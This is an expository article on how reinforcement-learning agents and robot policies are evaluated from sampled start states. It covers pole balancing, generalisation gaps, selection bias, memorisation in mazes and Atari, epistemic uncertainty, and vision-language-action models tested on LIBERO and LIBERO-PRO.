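# How trained AI agents perform from unseen start states, and how test coverage of those states is checked

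## What is being estimated when an agent is tested from sampled start states

An agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns each observation into an action. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to favour actions that earned reward, imitation learning fits it to recorded demonstrations, and neuroevolution mutates a population of networks and keeps those that perform best. Developers test policies trained by any of these methods by running episodes. An episode begins in a start state, meaning the full condition of the agent and environment at that moment, and runs until success, failure or a time limit. The episode's return is the sum of its rewards. Developers can test only finitely many start states, but the agent may later have to work from many others, so a test result only estimates the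 agent's performance across all of them.

### Two poles on a cart

A standard small example is a cart that must balance two poles, a task that Wieland introduced in 1991. As Pagliuca and Nolfi (2018) describe it in *Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution*, a 1 kg cart runs along a 4.8 m track and carries two hinged poles, one of them a metre long. Fifty times a second, the controller reads its sensors and pushes the cart left or right with a force of up to 10 newtons. The episode ends after 1,000 steps (20 simulated seconds), or earlier if either pole leans more than 36 degrees or the cart runs off the track. The return is the fraction of the 1,000 steps completed before the episode ends.

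Six numbers describe the state of the system: the cart's position and velocity, and each pole's angle and angular velocity. In the usual version of the task, these numbers are the same at the start of every episode, with the cart still in mid-track, the long pole tilted by 0.07 radians (4 degrees) and the short one upright. Pagliuca and Nolfi instead drew all six at random for each episode, with the cart up to 1.94 m from the centre and moving at up to 1.2 m/s, and both poles within 6 degrees of vertical. They also made the second pole half as long as the first, instead of the usual tenth. This makes the task harder because the system becomes more difficult to control as the two lengths approach each other, which *Half a Dozen Real-World Applications of Evolutionary Multitasking, and More* (2021) calls well known.

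The ranges, together with the rule for drawing from them, make up a start distribution: the probabilities with which start states occur.

### True performance and score

Write p for the start distribution and R(π, s₀) for the return that policy π can expect from start state s₀. The word "expect" matters because a policy that acts partly at random, or an environment with chance events, can produce different returns from the same start. The true performance of the policy is then

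J(π) = E[R(π, s₀)], with s₀ drawn from p.

This is the usual objective of reinforcement learning, as *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets it out. For the cart nobody can compute J exactly, because the six numbers vary continuously. A tester draws n start states, runs an episode from each, and averages the returns G₁ to Gₙ:

score = (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ) / n.

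Evolutionary researchers call this number fitness. If the n start states are drawn from p independently of the policy, the score is an unbiased estimate of J, meaning that it averages out to J over many repetitions of the test. Its typical error shrinks as n grows.

Pagliuca and Nolfi argue against treating the error as ordinary measurement noise. Measurement noise scatters readings around one underlying value, whereas a controller tested from varying start states has a separate value for each state. How much a given start lowers performance also depends strongly on the controller, so a start from which one network fails may be easy for another.

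J is also only a mean, so it doesn't show how success varies across start states. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) writes a robot policy's mean success as the average, over start states, of q, its probability of succeeding from each one. A policy that succeeds half the time from every start state has J = 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds from half of the start states and never from the rest. To tell such policies apart, the paper uses pass@k, the average over start states of 1 − (1 − q)^k, which is the chance of at least one success in k attempts from the same start. With k = 10, the first policy scores 0.999 and the second 0.5. In the paper's imitation-trained robot policies, later training could make success more reliable from easy start states and less reliable from harder ones, while the mean held steady or rose.

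### Training, selection and fresh testing

Developers use start states to train policies and to select which one to keep. To select a policy, they compare the candidates' scores on a selection set of start states. The candidates may be checkpoints saved during training, members of an evolved population, or programs. Developers may also set aside a fresh test set, which they use only to estimate J for the policy they kept. Only the test set gives an unbiased estimate, because only its start states are independent of the policy.

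A score measured on the training start states tends to exceed J, because training has shaped the policy to those states. The generalisation gap is the score on the start states used for training or selection minus true performance. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, estimated it by averaging returns over the training start states and subtracting the average over 100 held-out ones. A small gap does not prove that a policy is good. According to *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero, since it does equally badly everywhere. The survey recommends reporting the gap alongside test performance, never in place of it.

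Reusing the selection set for the final report causes a subtler problem. The policy may have learned nothing from those episodes, but the developer kept it because it scored well on them, so its score probably overstates J (selection bias). Robotics papers still report such scores, and some acknowledge it. *WireCraft* (2026), a simulated benchmark for handling cables and connectors, selected each policy's top three checkpoints using the evaluation episodes themselves, and describes the resulting figures as optimistic. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks for a humanoid robot, avoided the problem by averaging the scores of each run's last five checkpoints. It notes that picking the best of 20 means taking a maximum over noisy estimates. On its plate-moving task, the choice between these two ways of reporting scores even changed which of the methods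 with three training runs scored highest.

A third robotics paper, *SOAR* (2026), presents a method for robot manipulation and takes its main scores from the same evaluations that picked the checkpoints. It also compares the method with a rival, MP1, on separate episodes, using the last checkpoints of both instead of the chosen ones. *SOAR*'s method still had the higher mean in all five groups of tasks. This supports the ranking but does not measure how inflated the original scores were, because the checkpoints changed along with the episodes.

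A fresh test set becomes a selection set once a developer looks at the result and goes back to choose a different checkpoint.

### Unseen, shifted and infeasible start states

A start state can be new to the policy in more than one sense. In the mildest sense, it is a new draw from the distribution that supplied the training start states. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tests this case with small grid worlds that differ only in the start state, drawing the training and test sets independently from one distribution.

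Even so, some newly drawn start states differ from training much more than others. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state reachable if some policy could have reached it during training. They trained an agent from 40 start states in a grid of four rooms and tested it from 40 others. For one test set, they changed the agent's position and direction but kept the walls and goal from training, so the agent could have reached all of those states. For the other, they also moved the doorways, which the agent's actions cannot do, so those states were unreachable. In the cart example, a new tilt might well occur during a training episode, but a longer second pole could not.

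The doorways also show how broad the term "start state" is. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) prove in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* that a change of layout, goal or physics amounts to a change of start state if the agent's observations contain everything that affects what happens next.

Shifting the start distribution p changes J itself. A policy has one true performance over the starts in the laboratory and another over the starts it meets in use, and no number of laboratory episodes will estimate the second. Training a cart controller from the single standard start and then testing it from Pagliuca and Nolfi's random starts would be such a shift. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) ran the equivalent test on simulated walking robots and found that a narrow start distribution makes learning more efficient, while a broad one gives a more robust final policy.

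The effect of a shift in start states on performance varies. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box, then shifted its start states at test time by multiplying them by a factor. Returns in this task are negative, and closer to zero is better. The policy trained from 100 start states scored −49.7 without a shift, stayed between −49.2 and −51.4 at factors of 5 to 20, and fell to −58.9 only at a factor of 100. The policy trained from one start state scored −101.1 even without a shift. For this arm, training from too few start states lowered returns far more than a moderate shift did.

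When testing physical robots, the tester may deliberately choose start states close to the training ones. The sample evaluation in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) used ten start states similar to those in the training data, which the tester recreated by eye using an image overlay. The tester ran each policy twice from each state, which gave 20 episodes per policy but only ten start states, and the score describes performance near the training data.

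A start state is feasible if some policy could succeed from it, but some start states are not feasible. Pagliuca and Nolfi report that Khan, Ahmad, Khan and Miller let each pole start at any angle up to 0.6 radians, or 34 degrees. One pole can therefore start leaning 34 degrees to the left and the other 34 degrees to the right. Pushing the cart to the right raises the right-leaning pole but tips the other further over. A trial fails if either pole reaches 36 degrees, and no controller can keep both within that limit from this start.

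A related concept in control theory is the viability kernel, which *Safe Value Functions* (2021) defines as the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure forever. A system outside the kernel may not have failed yet, but it eventually will, whatever the controller does. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the definition to systems with chance events by requiring that failure be avoidable with probability one. A task with a time limit requires less, since a controller passes a 20-second task if it can delay falling until the time is up.

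If no policy can succeed from some start states, those states limit the highest possible score. For example, if they have a tenth of the probability in the start distribution, no policy can succeed in more than 90 per cent of episodes on average. A failure from one of these infeasible starts gives no information about the policy. Infeasible starts may still be useful in training. *Learning from Outside the Viability Kernel* (2018) gives a case in which a badly tuned controller can learn even though failure is inevitable from every start.

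### What a random seed fixes

Simulators draw their start states with a pseudo-random number generator, which is initialized with a number called the seed. The same seed normally gives the same start state. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the seed determines the whole level, and the standard protocol trains on 200 seeds and tests on the full range. "Training seeds" in such work means training start states, and Zhang and colleagues use the term this way when they refer to one seed or 100 for their throwing arm. In *SOAR*, however, the three "training seeds" are three separate training runs. Adding more of them would show how much the training procedure varies, but it would not add any start states to the training.

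Counting seeds can mislead in other ways too. In BiGym 2.0, Zhang and colleagues ran 100 evaluation episodes for most checkpoints, using a new seed for each episode to set where the objects lay. Three of the tasks ignore the seed and always reset to the same state, so 100 episodes there sample one start state. BiGym 2.0 also reports that a seed did not fix the start completely. After a reset with the same seed, the robot's configuration differed by 0.095 between a simulator that had already run an episode and a fresh one, and by 0.21 after 50 steps. The walking controller's internal state had survived the reset. Restoring that state as well made the trajectories match bit for bit.

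### What one episode covers

The usual pole task has a single start state, but the cart and poles pass through up to 1,000 others in 1,000 steps, and the controller has to handle all of them. Pagliuca and Nolfi give this as the reason why controllers evolved from one start state generalise at all. Training also benefits from this variety, since from one start state an agent with A possible actions per step can follow A^T different action sequences in an episode of T steps.

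After the start state, an agent's policy affects which states it meets. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) calls the states an agent meets while following its own policy on-policy states, and ranks good performance there as the weakest form of generalisation. A controller that steadies both poles in the first second keeps them near upright for the remaining 19 seconds, and those 950 steps add little evidence about how it would recover from a bad tilt.

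Witty and colleagues demonstrated the problem in Amidar, a game in which the player earns reward by tracing the lines of a board. They filled in one line segment before play began. This left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, yet its reward fell by a factor of about ten. Pole balancing gives similar results. *Evolving Genes to Balance a Pole* (2010) took controllers that had each kept a single pole up for 120,000 steps and tested them from a grid of 625 other start states. The best controller in one group succeeded from 422 of these states, and the worst from 3.

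### Fitted policies and lucky winners

A good score can mislead because the policy may be overfitted to its start states. Kenton and colleagues trained agents that performed perfectly in their training grids but still walked into lava in new ones. With a standard algorithm, this happened even after training on 1,000 grids. The training score may not reveal the problem. When Weltevrede and colleagues varied how long their agents explored, returns on the 40 training start states hardly changed, but the share of reachable states in which the agent acted optimally rose with more exploration.

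A good score can also mislead if the candidate was lucky. When each candidate draws its own start states, the top scorer in a run is likely to be one that drew easier states. Pagliuca and Nolfi report that the top scorer typically met favourable conditions and does much worse in others, so they retest the leading candidates in new conditions before choosing. *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions* (2017), a study of a related pole task, used 1,000 random trials per agent for this retest.

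How the developer draws the start states affects which error is more likely. *Learning and evolution* (2023) gave each pole-balancing controller eight trials, in one experiment from eight fixed start states and in another from new random ones. With fixed starts, no candidate gets an easier draw than its rivals, but evolution has thousands of chances to fit those eight states. With random starts, there is no fixed set to fit, but a candidate can score well by drawing easy states. A fresh test set reveals both errors because the score drops in either case, but the remedies differ. A fitted policy needs more varied training, whereas a lucky winner may have displaced a better policy that the developer has already discarded.

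## Why policies fail from start states they were not trained on

Training can produce a policy that works only from its training start states because the return from those states may not distinguish it from a policy that would also work elsewhere. When there are few training start states, even very different policies can earn the same return. A fresh test set can reveal that a policy has this problem, but it can't explain how training produced the policy.

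### Three ways to earn the same return

The usual pole-balancing task has a single start state. A good controller uses feedback control, meaning it counters whatever tilt its sensors measure. Suppose someone records the controller's 1,000 pushes and replays them with the sensors disconnected. In a deterministic simulator, the cart repeats the same motion, so the replay also gets a full return. If the long pole starts out leaning slightly further, the recorded pushes no longer fit the motion. Because an upright pole is unstable, the error grows with each step until a pole falls.

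A neural network can learn to behave like a recorded sequence of actions, even though it doesn't store one. Training shapes its outputs only for the observations it includes. If those come from a single trajectory, the network can pair each observation with the action that worked there and respond arbitrarily to everything else. Adding start states makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. If each start looks different, the network can learn to recognise it and reproduce the actions that succeeded from it. Neuroevolution can favour such policies too, since it also selects on return. Robot models trained on demonstrations can similarly memorise the layout of a scene.

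The network may also rely on a cue that happens to predict the right action during training. In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede and colleagues show this in a small world where an agent starts at one of the four tips of a cross and must reach the centre. Training uses only four start states, each with a different tip and a different background colour. An agent that goes straight to the centre needs a different move for each colour, so it can choose correctly by colour alone and ignore its position. Agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) solved all four training cases perfectly but failed when the background was white.

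### Atari games and memorised sequences

Researchers met the first of these problems in Atari 2600 games, which were widely used to test reinforcement learning in the 2010s. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) describes Brute, an earlier search algorithm that optimised a fixed sequence of actions without using any information from the screen. In a 2015 comparison, Brute beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 games.

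To stop fixed action sequences from scoring well, researchers added randomness to the tests. With no-op starts, the agent does nothing for a number of steps before it takes control, so it starts from a slightly different state. With human starts, it takes over partway through a game that a person has been playing. Machado and colleagues (2017) criticised human starts because a person's play can be biased and unrepresentative. They preferred sticky actions, where at each step there is a fixed probability, usually a quarter, that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it chose. A fixed sequence soon stops matching the state of such a game, and sticky actions did reveal that Brute relied on one.

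These protocols, which add randomness, detect policies that ignore their observations. It was unclear whether they would also detect a network that uses its observations to recognise its surroundings and repeat what worked there.

### Equal training reward, unequal test reward

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tested this with small computer-generated mazes, in which an agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on new mazes from the same generator. The best possible return in every maze was 2.1. On the easiest type of maze, the best agents earned 2.1 in training however many mazes they trained on. But on new mazes, agents with convolutional networks averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

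To measure how much the networks could memorise, the researchers then flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half. Each training maze kept the same flips every time it appeared, but the flips were random, so an agent could do well only by remembering individual mazes. With 1,000 such mazes, agents still earned 2.0 in training. With 10,000 they earned 1.2 to 1.3, well short of the maximum but far above the negative returns expected of an untrained agent. Their returns on test mazes stayed below zero.

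Adding randomness did little to prevent this memorisation. Starting each training episode at a random place in the maze improved test results somewhat, but agents could still fit the randomly flipped rewards almost perfectly. Sticky actions had much the same effect.

Adding randomness during testing also failed to detect agents that had memorised their training mazes. Agents trained without randomness were tested on those mazes with sticky actions (random repeats of the previous action), random starting places or both. Even agents that failed on new mazes kept high scores in all three tests. With sticky actions, an agent trained on 10 mazes scored about as well as one trained on 10,000. A repeated action moves the agent only slightly off its path, and a new starting place leaves the walls and objects where they were, so the agent can still recognise the maze.

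If return cannot separate these policies, something else must determine which one training finds, and the network's design is part of it. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, with fully connected ones, which must learn about each position separately. In the ordinary mazes an object is worth the same wherever it lies, so the convolutional design has a useful assumption built in. After training on 1,000 mazes, both types earned 2.1 in training, but on new mazes the convolutional agents earned 2.0 and the fully connected ones 1.6.

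According to Zhang and colleagues, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2017) called instead for simpler models, because linear policies and policies built on radial basis functions had generalised surprisingly well. Zhang and colleagues object that such models are unrealistic for tasks with highly complex dynamics. The maze results don't favour small networks either. Larger convolutional networks fitted the random rewards better than smaller ones did, yet after training on 100 ordinary mazes they earned 1.4 on new mazes, against 1.2 for the smaller ones. Their capacity to memorise did not stop them from generalising when the task had a regularity that suited their design.

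### How many start states training needs

In 2018 two further groups varied the number of training start states, and the number needed differed by a factor of thousands between tasks. Both trained fairly small networks from scratch, each for a single task, so their counts apply only to those networks and tasks.

Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 1 to 100 start states and tested them from new ones. In Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum must swing its tip upwards, about ten start states were enough for agents to generalise. In a single-pole balancing task, agents given the four numbers describing the cart and pole showed no generalisation gap. A gap appeared only when agents had to read the same information from images.

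The throwing arm's average test return rose from −101.1 with one training start state to −49.7 with 100, and most of that improvement came with the first five. The return was −74.6 with two start states, −52.8 with five and −53.7 with ten. Adding training start states did not always raise the return. When the researchers multiplied the test start states by 100, the policy trained from ten start states fell to −70.7, below the −64.5 of the policy trained from five.

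A small change to the task sharply increased the number of training start states needed. The researchers placed five boxes at random instead of one and gave the agent a number identifying the box that counted. Even with 100 training start states, returns were still lower in testing than in training. With only one training start state, test returns rose slightly and then fell as training continued, because the agent first learned something general and then fitted that one state.

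Zhang and colleagues also corrupted the rewards. They divided the states into three bins and, with a chosen probability, multiplied each bin's reward by a random number between −1 and 1 that was fixed for each start state. Agents with a single training start state learned the corrupted rewards easily. In pole balancing, agents with 100 start states could not fit all the corruptions and learned the true reward instead, unless every bin was corrupted. More start states therefore helped by making memorisation too hard for the network.

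Policies that were robust to new start states were not robust to every other disturbance. When the researchers added noise with variance 0.2 to the throwing arm's observations, the score of the policy trained from 100 start states dropped from −49.8 to −93.7.

Games with varied levels required far more start states. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character must pass obstacles to reach a coin at the far end of a level. As in Procgen, each level is a separate start state. The researchers trained agents with a three-layer convolutional network and a deeper one, using level sets of different sizes but the same number of training steps, and repeated the experiment five times. Only the coin gives a reward, so these scores out of 100 amount to the percentage of levels solved.

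| Training levels | Three-layer network, training | Three-layer network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

For the three-layer network, the training score was highest with 100 levels, where the test score was lowest. A developer who compared only training scores would have picked the worst agent in that column.

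Cobbe and colleagues also tested agents in random mazes where they could see only the nearby squares. After training on 16,000 mazes, agents scored 99.2 on the training mazes and 87.5 on the test mazes, and the gap did not close until they trained on 128,000. In a third task, with several coins scattered over platforms, the training score rose from 10.4 with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with unlimited levels. The researchers think that a larger set contains more easy levels, where agents can learn skills that help on the hard ones. If so, widening the start distribution can sometimes improve performance on the training starts as well.

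### Uncertainty about which environment the agent is in

Training may pick the wrong policy from several that perform equally well on the training start states. In addition, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that the best policy for the training start states may be the wrong kind of policy for new ones, even when both sets of states come from the same distribution.

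In one published example, a robot zookeeper must find the otter enclosure. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a map that marks the otters unambiguously. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so map-reading earns the higher return and training selects it. In a new zoo, the robot may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, peeking is the better policy for new zoos, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

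The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot has not seen enough maps to know how to read every new one. Many rules for reading maps agree on the training zoos and disagree elsewhere, and the robot can't tell which of them is true. Ghosh and colleagues express this formally. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If the agent cannot see part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Let D be the evidence from the training start states, and let P(M | D) be the probability, given that evidence, that M is the true environment. At the start of each episode, imagine drawing an environment M from these probabilities and placing the agent in it without revealing which one it is. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic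 POMDP. A policy's expected performance in it is

E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D),

where J_M(π) is the policy's true performance if M is the real environment. They prove that this equals the expected return at test time, provided that the prior beliefs behind P(M | D) are right. An agent that sees everything in its environment therefore still faces a problem of hidden information when its training start states are limited.

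In a guessing game, an agent must name the piece of clothing in a picture. Each wrong answer loses the agent one point, and it keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has made 100 guesses. Suppose that, given its training, the agent should think a new picture is 80 per cent likely to show a T-shirt and 20 per cent likely to show a coat. A policy that always gives the more likely answer will say "T-shirt" 100 times whenever the picture shows a coat, for an average of 20 wrong guesses per episode. A policy that tries "coat" after "T-shirt" fails averages 0.2 wrong guesses.

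The second policy needs to remember its last guess. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy for an agent without memory chooses each answer at random, with probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. Here that means guessing "T-shirt" two thirds of the time and "coat" one third, for an average of about 0.8 wrong guesses. The agent knows every answer on the training pictures, so it needs neither memory nor random guessing there. The researchers trained an agent on the game with DQN (deep Q-network, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action), and on new pictures it repeated its wrong guesses. Variants that guessed at random after a first mistake, or eliminated answers one by one, performed identically in training and did better on new pictures.

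*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), a shorter account of the same work, describes a similar failure in mazes. An agent that mistakenly walks into a wall sees the same view on its next step, chooses the same action and stays there. Better image recognition would make such mistakes rarer, and a policy that responds to failure could recover from them.

In theory, ordinary training is also enough when one policy is optimal in every environment that fits the evidence, because the agent doesn't need to know which of them it is in. Pole balancing plausibly comes close to this, since the physics is the same from every start state and one feedback rule can work for all of them. Tasks with mazes, maps or pictures are further from it, because each new start state contains something the agent has to interpret.

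Ghosh and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on its own random resampling of the training levels, and penalises each for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy can still choose any action that at least one of the four favours. They tested LEEP on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. LEEP had higher test returns than ordinary PPO in three games and about equal returns in the fourth, and its generalisation gap was smaller in all four. With only 50 levels of the maze game, PPO's test return, unlike LEEP's, fell during training until it was worse than that of the random policy it had started from.

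Four separately trained policies without the penalty also beat PPO on the maze game, so part of the benefit came from using several policies. LEEP's combined policy also has no memory of the episode, so it can hedge only by acting at random and cannot rule out options as it goes. The experiment supports hedging, but support for the stronger claim that agents need to adapt within an episode comes mostly from the theory and the guessing game.

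The theory also bears on whether randomness during training helps. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or rewarded the policy for being less predictable. Each change improved test scores more than any single technique they borrowed from supervised learning, such as randomly switching off parts of the network. In their maze study, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues also found some improvement from random starts, though they claimed that agents could still memorise. Ghosh and colleagues prove that randomness added without regard to the agent's uncertainty can fail badly, because the right amount differs from state to state. For example, an agent may need to try things in an unfamiliar maze but should follow the route it knows in a familiar one. Cobbe and colleagues likewise expected the benefit to vary considerably between environments.

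### States the agent could not have reached

The trained Amidar agent whose reward collapsed after Witty and colleagues filled in one line had always started from the same position. They then tested a set of such agents after making five kinds of change to the game: moving the player, filling in one to four lines, adding a line, shifting one enemy along its track, and removing one to four enemies. No action during training could have produced these states at the start of a game.

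Moving the player and filling in lines hurt performance the most. The agents mostly stood still, and often lost the game before completing a single line. A deep Q-network estimates the return it will earn from each state, and these estimates were always too high in the altered states. In the normal game, the errors were small and split about evenly between too high and too low.

The altered games might have been harder, so the researchers also trained agents on each kind of change. An agent trained with a moved player earned 90 per cent of the original agent's normal reward, and one trained with filled lines earned 77 per cent. In these two cases, most of the collapse therefore came from the original agent's policy. The cause is less clear for removed enemies, because an agent trained on that change earned only 14 per cent.

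Beginning each training episode with 50 random actions was the most effective change to training that Witty and colleagues tried. It nearly doubled the total reward in all the altered games and in positions taken from human play. Halving the size of the fully connected layers also helped, which again shows that network size has no consistent effect across these tasks. Longer training raised the reward in the normal game but slightly lowered it in the altered ones.

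### Exploring before the episode begins

Training with the 50 random actions improved the agent even in states it could not have reached, such as those with an enemy moved off its track or a distant line filled in. Weltevrede and colleagues explain this with their coloured cross. If the agent explores, it visits all four tips under every background colour. Each colour then occurs with all four correct moves, so the agent can't use colour to predict the correct one. An agent trained on these extra states is more likely to rely on its position, which also works against a white background. The extra states were not needed to solve the training cases, since an agent that goes straight to the centre never enters them.

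Exploration can also make an agent's value estimates less accurate. Many algorithms learn the value of an action, meaning the return that will follow it, partly from their own estimate for the next state. If exploration leads to states that the agent rarely visits, those estimates are based on other poor estimates. Weltevrede and colleagues measured this effect in the four-room grid, where they could calculate the correct values. Adding a small fraction of random moves to a DQN agent's training data slightly improved performance on new layouts but increased the value error, averaged over all states in the training layouts.

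Explore-Go aims to widen the range of states the agent trains on without that drawback. At the start of each training episode, a separate exploration policy moves the agent for a random number of steps. The agent then tries to solve the task from the state it has reached. It learns only from this attempt and discards the exploration steps. Because it follows its own policy from the new start state to the end of the episode, it observes what its actions lead to, and its value estimates improve.

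The researchers trained agents on 200 layouts of the four rooms and tested them on 200 others that the agents could not have reached. Explore-Go raised test returns with both DQN and PPO, over 20 training runs each, and with DQN it also lowered the value error. The comparison counted the exploration steps that Explore-Go discards, so its agents learned from less data than the baseline agents. A method that kept exploring throughout training covered more of the states but had a larger value error and did worse on new layouts. Explore-Go also improved test results in a first-person game where the agent must find a vest in a labyrinth.

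Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and value error. Explore-Go changes both at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed to its success. Most of the tasks also involve reaching some place or position, and exploration may be less useful in tasks that are difficult for other reasons.

### Whether held-out start states are the right test

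Most of these experiments test agents from start states kept out of training. Witty and colleagues call the usual separation of training and test sets misleading in reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the researcher collects the data and the model has no influence over it, but a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data by acting. Testing an agent on a withheld part of that data shows how well it uses experience but not how well it explores, so an agent might pass while performing well in only a small part of the environment. They add that real environments have so many possible states that an agent will probably meet new ones in use. An outside evaluator may not have access to the training episodes, so cannot know which states the agent has seen. Witty and colleagues therefore propose testing in states that the agent could never have reached.

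Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues recommend keeping training and test data separate, even in highly random environments, because nothing else they tried showed which agents would do well on new mazes. Agents with very different results on new mazes performed alike on the training mazes, with or without sticky actions and random starts. Cobbe and colleagues agree that the most useful measure comes from training on a fixed set of levels and testing on others.

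The two sides are partly talking about different splits. The objection about exploration applies to withholding recorded experience. It is much weaker when the tester withholds start states, as in the maze study. There the agent gathers its own experience from the training starts and must complete whole episodes from the new ones, so if it explored badly, its test return will be lower. The new mazes also meet Witty and colleagues' requirement, because no action in a training maze can rearrange its walls. A test from new positions inside the training mazes would not meet it, and that was the test that failed to detect memorisation.

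The objection still applies to states that a test never visits. Episodes from held-out start states estimate true performance over the start distribution, but they provide little information about a state that is rare in that distribution and that the policy normally avoids. In Amidar, every game begins in the same state, so there are no other start states to hold out. Altering the game can expose a weakness that no number of ordinary episodes would reveal. But because the experimenter chooses the alterations, an average over them does not estimate how often the agent will fail in use.

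## Robot and computer-use agents tested on layouts close to their training data

Current robot policies are far larger than the networks in the maze, game and throwing experiments, and they learn from huge collections of images, text and robot recordings before they are trained on the task at hand. This might help them cope better with new start states, but the usual test is a poor check of that, because its start states are so close to the training ones that a policy can pass largely by repeating the movements it was shown. The best policies succeed in well over 90 per cent of episodes on this test.

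### Vision-language-action models and the LIBERO test

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers usually take a vision-language model with billions of parameters, train it on large robot datasets and then fine-tune it on a few demonstrations of the target task and scene (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos et al., *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026). Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, divide each dimension of movement into 256 bins and predict a bin much as a language model predicts a word. Others, such as π0 and its successor π0.5, add a second network that generates continuous movements.

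Many developers report results on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated household tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced it in *LIBERO* (2023) to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and should retain the earlier ones. Each task consists of a start distribution and a goal. A file lists the objects in the scene, where each may start and its initial condition, and the episode ends once the simulator detects that the goal has been met. People steered the simulated arm through 50 demonstrations of each task.

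VLA developers mostly use 40 of these tasks, in four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the robot must tell two identical bowls apart by their location. The Object suite changes the item to be moved in each task, the Goal suite changes the goal within one scene, and the Long suite has longer tasks. After fine-tuning on the demonstrations, developers typically run 50 episodes per task, or 2,000 in all. *Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists average success rates of 76.5 per cent for OpenVLA, 94.1 for π0 and 96.9 for π0.5.

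LIBERO's test episodes have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals as the demonstrations. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *LIBERO-PRO* as too small to see. They conclude that LIBERO overestimates the models' abilities. More precisely, LIBERO estimates performance over a very narrow distribution of starting positions, and people misuse the result when they take it as evidence about a wider one. Even within the narrow distribution, fifty episodes could miss a rare starting position from which a model fails.

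### Moving the objects

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO to test a wider range of conditions. It starts from LIBERO's tasks and changes one thing at a time: the objects' colour, texture or size; their positions; the wording of the instruction; the task itself; or the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 episodes per task.

One experiment shifted the target object by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 failed every trial when the shift exceeded 0.2 units, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at shifts up to about 0.4. The paper reporting the experiment doesn't define the unit. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) calculates from the benchmark's files that 0.1 units is 7 cm, so the limits are about 14 and 28 cm.

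When these models fail, they appear to replay a learned movement instead of using feedback to adjust it. One model, told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing, reached for the bottle's usual place even after researchers had removed the bottle. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the model grasped the can. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the movement. These examples come from a single task, so they don't show how often each error occurs.

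The collapse in accuracy that the abstract of *LIBERO-PRO* reports, from over 90 per cent to 0.0 per cent, occurs in some models under some changes. The benchmark's public leaderboard uses a different position test, in which objects exchange places. OpenVLA and π0 score zero on this test in all four suites, but π0.5 succeeds in 38 per cent of episodes in the Goal suite, 20 per cent in Spatial, 17 per cent in Object and 8 per cent in Long. When only the objects' appearance changes, π0.5 scores between 92 and 98 per cent.

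The leaderboard ranks models by their mean score over all five kinds of change, which hides failures when objects change position. Singh and Kanjilal point out that OpenVLA has a mean of 52 per cent although it scores zero whenever objects swap places or the task changes. Altered colours and reworded instructions leave the layout and task unchanged, so a model that replays its training can still score highly on them. OpenVLA averages 95 per cent across those two kinds of change but 0 across changed positions and changed tasks, while π0.5 averages 96 and 11 per cent.

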